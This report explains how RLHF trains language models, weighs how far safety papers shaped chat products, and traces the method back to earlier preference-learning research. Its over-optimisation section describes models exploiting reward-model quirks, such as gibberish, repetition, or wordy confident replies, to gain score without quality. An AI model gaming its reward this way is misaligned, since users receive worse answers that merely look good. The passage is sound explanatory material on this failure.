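# From Research Papers to Chat Products: Tracing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

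## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games, and later to language models, which are programs that generate text. It became widely known after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train it.

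Reinforcement learning is older and more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Usually a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and nothing otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for a clear explanation or a tactful letter, but most people can tell which of two letters is better. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with one fitted to people's judgments of this kind.

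The version that became standard for language models has three stages, which follow a much longer phase called pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described it in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

### Pretraining, and why it is not enough

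A language model is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters; the largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of web pages and books to adjust the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, the computer draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

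A pretrained model can do a lot, because predicting text well takes grammar, many facts and some reasoning. By default, however, it continues a document. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, explained the consequence to the magazine Fortune (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). If a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, the model may respond with more requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. On a web page, the user's request could easily appear in a list of similar requests, so another one is a good prediction.

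Ouyang and colleagues published real examples of this failure. One prompt defined "serendipity" and ended with an instruction to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction. Another prompt contained a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper, though it did answer this question roughly half the time.

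GPT-3 often had the ability to do what users asked, but drawing it out was difficult. Users could write a request as the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer, for instance by putting a few solved examples before it. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. The three stages of RLHF training make such tricks less necessary, and they take far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. The first stage of further training took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI's announcement of the InstructGPT models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the process as mostly "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do.

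### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

The first stage is imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, and had them write good replies to prompts. For the serendipity prompt, the contractor wrote a sentence about a lucky meeting. The contractors wrote such demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. Some prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models on a test page of OpenAI's API, a paid service that let other companies' software use its models. The contractors wrote others themselves. At the start they had to write all the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3.

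Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these examples trains the model as pretraining does, by raising the probability of the next token, but each text is now a request followed by a suitable reply. Lambert describes the usual practice of calculating the loss only on the reply's tokens, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. The result is an instruction model, which does what a prompt asks instead of just continuing it.

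Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits. Each demonstration gives the model one reply to copy, token by token, but doesn't show which of two passable replies is better or which replies to avoid. Good demonstrations also take time to write.

### Stage two: the reward model

In the second stage, people judged replies instead of writing them. A model generated four to nine replies to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Each ranking yielded many pairwise comparisons, from six for four replies to 36 for nine. The rankings covered 33,000 training prompts.

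These comparisons train the reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. That number is the score for a given prompt and reply. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest InstructGPT model, partly to save computing and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

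A ranking contains an order but no scores, so the method needs a link between the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. When A is ahead by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a deficit of 1 gives 27%. Because only the difference between scores matters, scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0, and the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT researchers set it by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

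Training then fits the reward model's scores to the contractors' choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice. If the contractor preferred A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scored A 1 point above B and 1.31 when it scored A 1 point below. Adjusting the model's parameters to lower the average loss raises the scores of preferred replies and lowers those of rejected ones. Because the model works on the text itself, it can also score replies that nobody has ranked.

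The resulting score predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on some contractors' choices, the models predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and other contractors' choices 70% of the time. That is respectable, but it leaves plenty of noise. The formula is also a simplification, because it assigns each reply one underlying strength and treats disagreement as random error. If half the contractors like short answers and the other half like long ones, a single score cannot represent both groups.

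The instructions given to the judges also shape the reward model. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may therefore have favoured replies that hedged, and the reward model would then have scored hedging highly.

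### Stage three: reinforcement learning

In the third stage, the fine-tuned model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model rather than a person scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts for this stage, without any human labels. This saves considerable human work, because a reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons can score any number of new replies using only computing power. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved model's replies, training a new reward model on them, and using it to train the model further.

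Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model during training and does not need it when a customer uses the product. Training changes the language model's parameters so that its first response is already the kind people prefer. Kahn instead described InstructGPT as guessing which of its responses a person would most likely prefer and outputting that one. Developers can do that too, but it selects among responses at the time of use rather than changing the model.

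Chasing the score alone goes wrong. The reward model has seen comparisons between fairly ordinary replies, and its scores for bizarre text mean little. Reinforcement learning, however, will find bizarre text if it happens to score well. The standard remedy is to subtract a cost for drifting away from the model as it stood after stage one. Training then maximises the average, over prompts x and the model's own replies y, of

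r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to the reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the fine-tuned starting model gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term is the KL penalty, which is weighted by β and is zero when the two models are identical.

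In an invented example, a sensible reply has a reward of 2, and training has made it 20 times as likely as it was at the start. A string of gibberish has a reward of 3 because of a quirk in the reward model, and training has made it a billion times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and 20.7, and the penalty subtracts β times the logarithm from each reward. When β is 0.1, the sensible reply scores 1.7 and the gibberish 0.9. When β is 0.01, they score 1.97 and 2.8, so training favors the gibberish.

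Lambert derives the exact model that training would produce if it reached the optimum. Its probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a reply's odds over another by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a small enough penalty, a slight lead in reward can make a reply nearly certain, whether or not the lead reflects anything people care about.

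This failure is called over-optimisation. The reward keeps rising while the quality of the replies levels off and then falls. In severe cases, Lambert writes, developers see problems such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, runs of special characters, and mathematical working that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. In milder cases, the replies are wordy and confident, and score well without being more helpful. Lambert also describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A KL penalty slows over-optimisation but cannot eliminate it, because the score only approximates what people want.

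If the penalty is too large, the model barely changes during training. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some standard academic tests. Raising β sharply reduced the reward and still did not fully restore performance on two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the third stage worked better, and they gave the name InstructGPT to the models trained this way.

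Proximal policy optimization (PPO) carried out the updates. It compares a reply's reward with the reward another network predicted, then makes the reply's tokens more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. PPO also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. This keeps each round's changes small, whereas the KL penalty restrains how far the model moves from its starting point overall.

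### A word with two senses

Strictly, RLHF is the procedure just described, reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Lambert writes that the term has colloquially become synonymous with several overlapping approaches, and he uses it broadly himself, calling rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model picks out the best, and the model trains to imitate those. Human preferences shape the result, but the final step is supervised fine-tuning. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, make it even less clear what counts as RLHF.

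The difference can determine whether a statement about a product is true. One example is "OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF", which refers to a model the company offered through its API in 2022. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, a procedure it called FeedME. The statement is true in the wide sense, because OpenAI used human ratings to select outputs for training, but false in the strict sense, because FeedME involves no reinforcement learning. The same statement about the later model text-davinci-003 is true in both senses, because OpenAI trained that model with PPO against a reward model.

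People who followed the field closely got this wrong. In the discussion of *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one commenter admitted to having assumed that text-davinci-002 was InstructGPT, and therefore trained with RLHF, and thought many others had made the same mistake. The strict sense is more useful for questions of history, because a company could have come up with fine-tuning on highly rated examples without reading any papers about reward models. From here on, "RLHF" without a qualifier refers to the strict sense.

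This report examines the claim that the training method of commercial chat assistants came from papers by safety researchers. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, to its product. Ten months later, the company announced that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT except for slight differences in data collection. The usual account extends this history to the assistants of OpenAI's rivals.

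## What would show that a research paper led to a product?

The usual account combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

- Descent: the company's way of training came from the published research.
- Use: the company trained the product in question by this method.
- Effect: the method made the product better than it would otherwise have been.
- Counterfactual credit: without the research, the method would have reached products later or never.

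A product can use a method without having come from the papers about it. Engineers who had never read a paper on RLHF might collect customers' ratings, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions as a reward. A team might also learn RLHF from the papers, try it, and then release a model trained in a simpler way, so a product can come from the papers without using their method. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came close to this, since the company had already trained research models with reinforcement learning but trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a simpler method.

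A product's use of a method does not prove that the method improved it. Supervised fine-tuning might have produced most of the improvement before reinforcement learning began, which can be tested by comparing versions of the same model with and without the reinforcement learning stage. The product's popularity is a poor substitute for that comparison, because price, design and timing also attract users. Even if the method did improve the product, the papers may deserve little credit if other groups would soon have developed it anyway. If those groups were six months away, the papers brought the method forward by six months. Anyone who claims this kind of credit should therefore state how much sooner the method arrived, and what they imagine removing from history. Removing a single paper is a much smaller change than removing the whole line of research, or the people behind it, who might have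 built the same thing without publishing.

### Process tracing

ChatGPT launched only once, so nobody can compare launches that had the research behind them with launches that did not. Political scientists face the same problem when they study wars and revolutions, and one method they use is process tracing. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, defines it as analyzing evidence about processes and sequences of events within a single case to develop or test explanations of that case. The investigator works out what should have happened along the way if an explanation were true, including who should have told whom what and when, then looks for evidence that it did. Bennett compares this to detective work, which can proceed forward from the suspects or backward from the crime.

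Bennett advises investigators to consider many explanations and to test them all equally hard. The claim that a product's method came from a paper has several rivals. The company's engineers may have reinvented the method, or they and the paper may both have drawn on older work. The company may also have used the method first and published it afterwards, so that the influence ran from product to paper. The political scientist David Collier set out this way of testing explanations in a 2011 article, and his *2019 Addendum* (2019) stresses that rival explanations need not exclude one another. For instance, research might have supplied the method, and customers' complaints the reason to use it.

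In 1997, Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, distinguished four kinds of test, which the British education charity TASO describes in its *Process tracing briefing*. Later writers sorted the tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim, sufficient, both or neither. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* outlines this approach.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain possible. If a company took its method from a paper, someone there must have known what was in the paper before training began. Failing this test rules the claim out, but passing it adds little support, because people read many papers they never use. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but a claim can be true without it. A memo from before the training with instructions to implement the paper's formula would nearly prove that the method came from the paper. The lack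 of such a memo would prove little, since companies seldom release them. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a citation, only makes a claim somewhat more or less plausible. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Complete training records for the released model would provide such a test of whether the company used the paper. Tests this strong are rare in social science, so investigators usually have to combine weaker ones.

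The differences between the tests are easier to see as probabilities. Bennett explains that the reasoning behind process tracing is Bayesian: an investigator starts with some degree of belief in each explanation and revises it according to how probable each explanation made the evidence. With odds in place of probabilities, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

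The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the claim is that a company trained a certain chatbot with RLHF, and the odds start at 1:1. The company then publishes a technical document giving the size of the reward model and the weight of the KL penalty. To use invented numbers, say a company would publish such a document 60% of the time if it had trained the chatbot with RLHF and 3% of the time if it had not, perhaps because the document described a research version of the model. The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20, so the odds become 20:1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. A sceptic who started at 1:10 would end at 2:1, or 67%.

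If the company publishes no such document, the ratio is 40/97, or about 0.41, and a reader who started at 50% drops to 29%. The rest of this table is calculated the same way. Every starting figure in the table is invented, and the reader always begins at 50%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after finding it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
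| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 60% | 3% | 95% | 29% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence depends on the claim being tested. The technical document has a ratio of 20 for the claim that the company used RLHF. Its ratio is close to 1 for the claim that RLHF helped, because a company that expected it to help would have used and described it whether or not it did. A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 would raise the odds from 20:1 to 400:1, but ten news stories that quote the same announcement add almost nothing to it.

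Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, and political scientists disagree about how much formal calculation to do. Bennett considers a full formal analysis unsuitable for most case studies and describes the explicit Bayesian version as promising but unproven. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defended it against critics who doubted that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Making even rough estimates helps researchers remember to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if their favoured explanation were wrong, which is easy to forget when the evidence fits.

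### Two studies of the 1960s

The US Defense Department once tried to find out what its research spending had bought. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including Polaris and Minuteman missiles, naval mines and a cargo aircraft. Each team compared its system with its predecessor, listed the new science and technology, and traced each item back to "events", in which someone had a novel idea and then examined or tested it. The teams had about three months per system and documented 710 events.

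They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, or research with no practical problem in view. The results favored the Defense Department, which had run the study. The department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the years that mattered most, against about $6 billion from industry and other federal agencies, so one might have expected 40% of the useful knowledge to come from elsewhere. The study attributed 95% of it to work the department had supported directly or indirectly.

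Scientists attacked the findings, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). The researchers charted the main historical events behind each one. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, done for knowledge without special regard to its application.

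The most obvious difference between the studies is the time window. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, a period of about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovations. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before an innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones, which were research towards a specific application. A 20-year limit would have excluded all of these earlier events and, by a rough estimate, reduced the nonmission share in TRACES from 70% to between 40% and 55%. That is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%, so the window can explain only part of the disagreement.

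Much of the rest comes from the choice of cases and events. Hindsight's teams recorded only what was new since the previous system, so they left out any science the two systems shared. Most of their cases were upgrades, where one would expect engineering to dominate. TRACES studied new kinds of inventions and stopped at their introduction, which left out the years of engineering that followed. Its teams also had wide discretion in classifying events, and could have counted the development of a new material as nonmission research where Hindsight would have called it technology. Hindsight also weighted every event equally, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement to a component.

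The same choices arise with RLHF, where two historians can count accurately and still distribute the credit very differently depending on where they start. A historian who starts with OpenAI's first instruction models will mostly find engineering inside one company. Someone who starts with the statistics of paired comparisons will find a long academic history in which safety researchers appear near the end.

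Neither count can show that a product would not have existed without a particular piece of research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering denied that its results were evidence against the value of fundamental research, and argued that people ignorant of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. That argument is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of how transistors work, and the tally of events adds no evidence for it.

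### What patent citations record

Patents offer a way to trace research without asking a team to choose the important events. An American patent lists earlier patents and other sources on its front page, and researchers can match some of those sources to scientific papers. Narin and colleagues did this for patents issued in 1987–88 and 1993–94 in *The Increasing Linkage Between US Technology and Public Science* (1997). They found that 73% of the papers cited by US industry patents were public science, which AIP's *Study Demonstrates Importance of Publicly-funded Science to Industry* describes as work from universities, governments and other public institutions. This percentage is a share of the papers cited, so it doesn't show how many patents depended on any paper.

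Computers later made the matching much easier. Ahmadpoor and Jones used such links in 2017 to measure the distance between science and technology in different fields. Marx and Fuegi released a large set of patent-to-paper citations that many economists now use. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, call these citations the standard large-scale proxy for links between science and technology and describe their flaws.

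Patent citations are an imperfect record of the research behind an invention. According to the National Science Foundation, inventors must cite all "prior art", the earlier work on which an application is based. But the list mainly serves to mark the legal limits of the invention, so it can differ a good deal from what the inventor read. In surveys of inventors, between 30% and 65% of patents whose inventors reported relying on research cited no scientific paper. Of the papers that patents did cite, between 50% and 70% had not been important to the invention.

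We can estimate a likelihood ratio from these figures. If we assume that inventors who did not rely on research never cite it, then finding no citation multiplies the odds of reliance by between 0.3 and 0.65. Even odds would fall to a probability of between 23% and 39%, which is far from proof that research played no part. A citation that does appear is strong evidence in one sense, because it raises the chance that a particular paper, out of millions, mattered to a given patent from almost zero to between 30% and 50%, but this still leaves open whether the paper mattered.

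Arts and Melluso instead searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2023 for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers. Only 22% of the patents cited a paper, but 96% contained at least one such phrase. This measure probably overstates the influence of papers, since a chemist can write "polypropylene" without having drawn on the paper that introduced the word. Because nearly every patent contains such a phrase, finding one is weak evidence that a patent built on a paper. Arts and Melluso also ran a narrower, more informative check on cases with strong evidence that a patent built on a specific paper, for example because an inventor had co-written it. The patents cited the paper only 26% to 56% of the time.

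Citations also favour recent work, as Hindsight's window did. Patents cited papers that were on average 10 years old when the inventors applied, but reused scientific phrases that were on average 46 years old. Influence also doesn't always run from science to industry. Of the phrases that appeared in both papers and patents, 43% appeared first in a patent. For example, the biotechnology company Immunex introduced the name of the immune-system protein interleukin-7 in a 1988 patent application, and 997 scientific papers later used it. Dates therefore matter a great deal for RLHF, because some of the central papers come from the company that sold the product.

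### How each kind of evidence can mislead

A company's announcement is fairly good evidence that it used a method. If OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT with RLHF, many employees would have known the announcement was false, and the company had little to gain from naming the wrong method. The loose meaning of "RLHF" is a bigger worry than lying. An announcement is much weaker evidence that the method improved the product, because marketing departments call new products better whatever the cause. A company also looks better if it calls its work "alignment research" rather than "product tuning". Admissions that go against a company's interest deserve more weight, such as the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some academic tests.

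Model documentation tends to be more specific, but it may describe the wrong model. Companies give similar names to several versions, and a paper may cover the research version while customers use another, as with text-davinci-002. A false claim that a method was used might also look almost the same as a true one, since the writers may have copied a phrase from the previous release or used "RLHF" in its broad sense. These errors are less likely when the documentation gives an exact version number and names the algorithm.

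Companies often publish nothing about their training, and this silence is weak evidence of whether they use RLHF. TASO repeats an example from the process-tracing literature in which someone feels in a pocket for change and finds none, which is strong evidence that there is none. Outsiders can't search a company's private records in the same way. A firm that uses RLHF and wants to keep the details from its rivals will be silent, and a firm that has abandoned RLHF may be silent too, so the likelihood ratio of the silence is close to 1.

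Researchers sometimes cite papers that did not influence them, whether to satisfy reviewers, to place their own work in a field, or to acknowledge a similar idea they discovered late. Arts and Melluso mention a survey in which 9,000 academics judged that more than half of the papers they had cited had influenced them only slightly. If a company's researchers had invented RLHF on their own, their paper would very probably still cite the earlier papers.

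Code can provide better evidence that a product came from a paper. Two teams working separately from the same equations will write similar programs, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd constant or make the same mistake. A shared mistake would be nearly conclusive. However, public code is often a research version tidied up for release, while the product's code stays private.

A patent application dates an idea and names its inventors, but it is poor evidence that a product uses the idea. Companies also patent methods to block competitors or gain bargaining power, and the application looks the same even if the method is never used in a product. The lack of a patent is also poor evidence against use, since a company may prefer to keep a method secret or publish it.

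Staff moves deserve more attention than their sparse documentation suggests. Hindsight's investigators found that knowledge passed from science to technology, and from technology to application, largely through personal contact. If someone who wrote a paper joins the team that trains a product, the product is more likely to descend from that paper, even if nobody cites it. But some of these moves would happen even if the paper had no influence, because researchers change jobs often and companies hire well-known people and then give them other work. A record of who did which task is therefore much stronger evidence than a list of names. When the same people wrote the paper and built the product, it is also harder to tell how much the paper contributed, because they might have built the product just as soon without writing it.

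Memoirs and interviews that come after a success need particular care, because people tend to remember the idea that worked and forget the alternatives that once looked equally promising. Hindsight's teams depended on hundreds of people who searched their files and memories across 25 years. Few interviewers seek out the teams whose products failed. The documentary record is also selective, because, as Bennett warns, organisations preserve some documents and discard others. Even so, an email or a talk from before November 2022 is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought they were doing than an interview they gave once ChatGPT was famous.

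Most of this evidence concerns what one company did, so it shows little about what would have happened without the research. Evidence on whether the research made a difference has to come largely from what other groups were building, how far they had got, and whether they had read the papers. If people who had not read the papers discovered the method at nearly the same time, that would strongly suggest it would have been developed anyway.

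## Where did learning a reward from human comparisons begin?

Psychologists were turning comparisons into scores by the 1920s. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people consider different crimes. Few people can put a number on that, but most can say which of two crimes is worse. Thurstone assumed that how serious a crime seems varies from moment to moment, following the bell-shaped normal curve, and that people pick whichever crime seems worse at the time. If 84% of people call crime A worse than crime B, A is one standard deviation above B on his scale. If 50% do, the two crimes have the same score.

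In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that reward models use. Their formula uses a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal curve, but this makes little practical difference because, once rescaled, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had derived the same formula in 1929 to rank chess players.

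Both models score a fixed list of items. A researcher who has collected comparisons of 20 crimes gets 20 scores, and has to collect more comparisons to score a twenty-first. RLHF needs a way to score things nobody has judged, and a program that changes its behaviour to raise the score. Researchers in robotics and machine learning worked on both long before anyone applied them to chatbots.

### Training by approval

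Some early programs treated people's reactions as the reward itself. One was Cobot, a software character in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, which learned from the approval and disapproval of several users. But such a program learns only while somebody is reacting to it. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, a system that instead trained a model to predict the reactions.

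A person watched the program and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Each press corrected a model that estimated how much the trainer would approve of a given action in a given situation. The program then took the action with the highest estimate, even if the trainer had stopped paying attention. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

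Nine people trained programs to play Tetris by signaling approval, and 19 trained them on Mountain Car the same way. At least a quarter of each group could not write code. By their third game, the Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while several automatic methods had barely begun to learn. Those methods eventually did much better, and the best cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

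TAMER already used a learned model in place of the human judge, which is the central idea of a reward model. But its trainers approved or disapproved of actions instead of comparing them, and the program did not plan for future approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, so the program can choose whichever action the trainer would like best now.

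### Ranking behaviour

Two teams presented ways of combining comparisons with reinforcement learning at the same European conference in 2011. Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues described theirs, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), as a first step towards joining the two fields. One of their test problems was choosing drug doses for simulated cancer patients, which they picked because any number assigned to a patient's death would be artificial. The program tried each of four doses, followed its current strategy to the end of the treatment, and ranked the doses by outcome. From many such rankings it learned which dose to prefer in which situation. The outcomes were compared by a fixed rule rather than a person. Survival ranked above death, and of two surviving patients, the one with both a smaller tumour and less toxicity ranked higher.

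The other team, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also had a problem with no obvious numerical reward. Their paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, was motivated by swarms of small robots. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, and so cannot demonstrate the behaviour by hand. But the engineer can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In their method, a robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the program fits a score to the rankings. The robot then searches for a behaviour with a higher score, with a bonus for trying something different, and demonstrates it next.

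The program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into types and described each demonstration by the share of time spent in each type. The score was a weighted sum of these shares, and the program chose the weights so that preferred demonstrations scored higher. In a maze, the robot reached its goal after showing the expert 39 behaviours on average, compared with 140 without a learned score to filter out bad candidates. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an area while staying close together, the learned score cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

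A year later, in *APRIL*, the same team (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the program pick the demonstration whose ranking was expected to be most useful. On Mountain Car and the cancer problem, it needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration of the task. The team also suggested that future systems could learn from parts of a demonstration, since an expert might like or dislike only some of it.

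In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did have the expert compare parts of trajectories. Their system showed two short clips, most only 10 or 20 steps long, that began in the same situation, and the expert chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The probability of each choice followed a normal curve, as in Thurstone's model. The system learned a range of guesses about the strategy the expert had in mind, rather than a reward in the usual sense, and narrowed that range with each answer. It learned to balance a pole on a cart, keep a bicycle upright, swing a two-jointed robot into a handstand and drive the Mountain Car. On the Mountain Car task, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as 500 random ones.

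Both teams simulated human preferences in these experiments. Akrour's team wrote rules that favoured, for example, whichever robot got closer to the goal, and Wilson's team built an automated expert that compared each clip with a strategy they had designed by hand. This made the experiments easy to repeat, but it left open whether the methods would work with tired, careless or inconsistent judges. Wilson's automated expert made random errors when two clips were hard to tell apart, and in 2014 *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, allowed for the user's limited competence. By 2013 the field was already large enough for Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz to write a preliminary survey of it.

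### The 2017 experiments

Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind took the approach to much harder tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time:

1. A neural network called the policy controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
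2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices and supplies the rewards for the first process.

The reward predictor gives every moment of a clip a number, and the clip's score is the sum. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person will choose each one. Christiano and colleagues adjusted this probability by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people occasionally click the wrong button even on an easy pair. A lead of 3 points, which normally means a probability of 95.3%, then means 0.9 × 95.3% + 5%, or about 91%, and no lead can raise the probability above 95%. Without the adjustment, one wrong click on an obvious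 pair could distort the scores badly. The researchers also trained several predictors on different samples of the choices, averaged them, and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

For the first tests, the researchers chose tasks with a programmed reward, hid it from the system, and used it to measure success. This let them compare the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also replaced the human judges with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward, which showed how much human error reduced performance.

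On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as an artificial one and equally useful. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest this was because the predictor also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which gives a learner earlier guidance. On the task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The human results are weaker evidence than the artificial ones because each comes from a single run rather than an average of five, and because one of the paper's authors did the judging on two of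 the eight tasks.

Seven Atari games proved harder. The researchers blacked out the score and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. With 3,300 artificial comparisons, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a lot but never caught up. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put it more bluntly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Q*bert and Breakout.

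In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the system trained on human judgements beat the standard algorithm. Players score by overtaking, and a program that acts at random seldom overtakes anyone, so the standard algorithm had little to learn from. The human judges favoured any progress towards passing a car.

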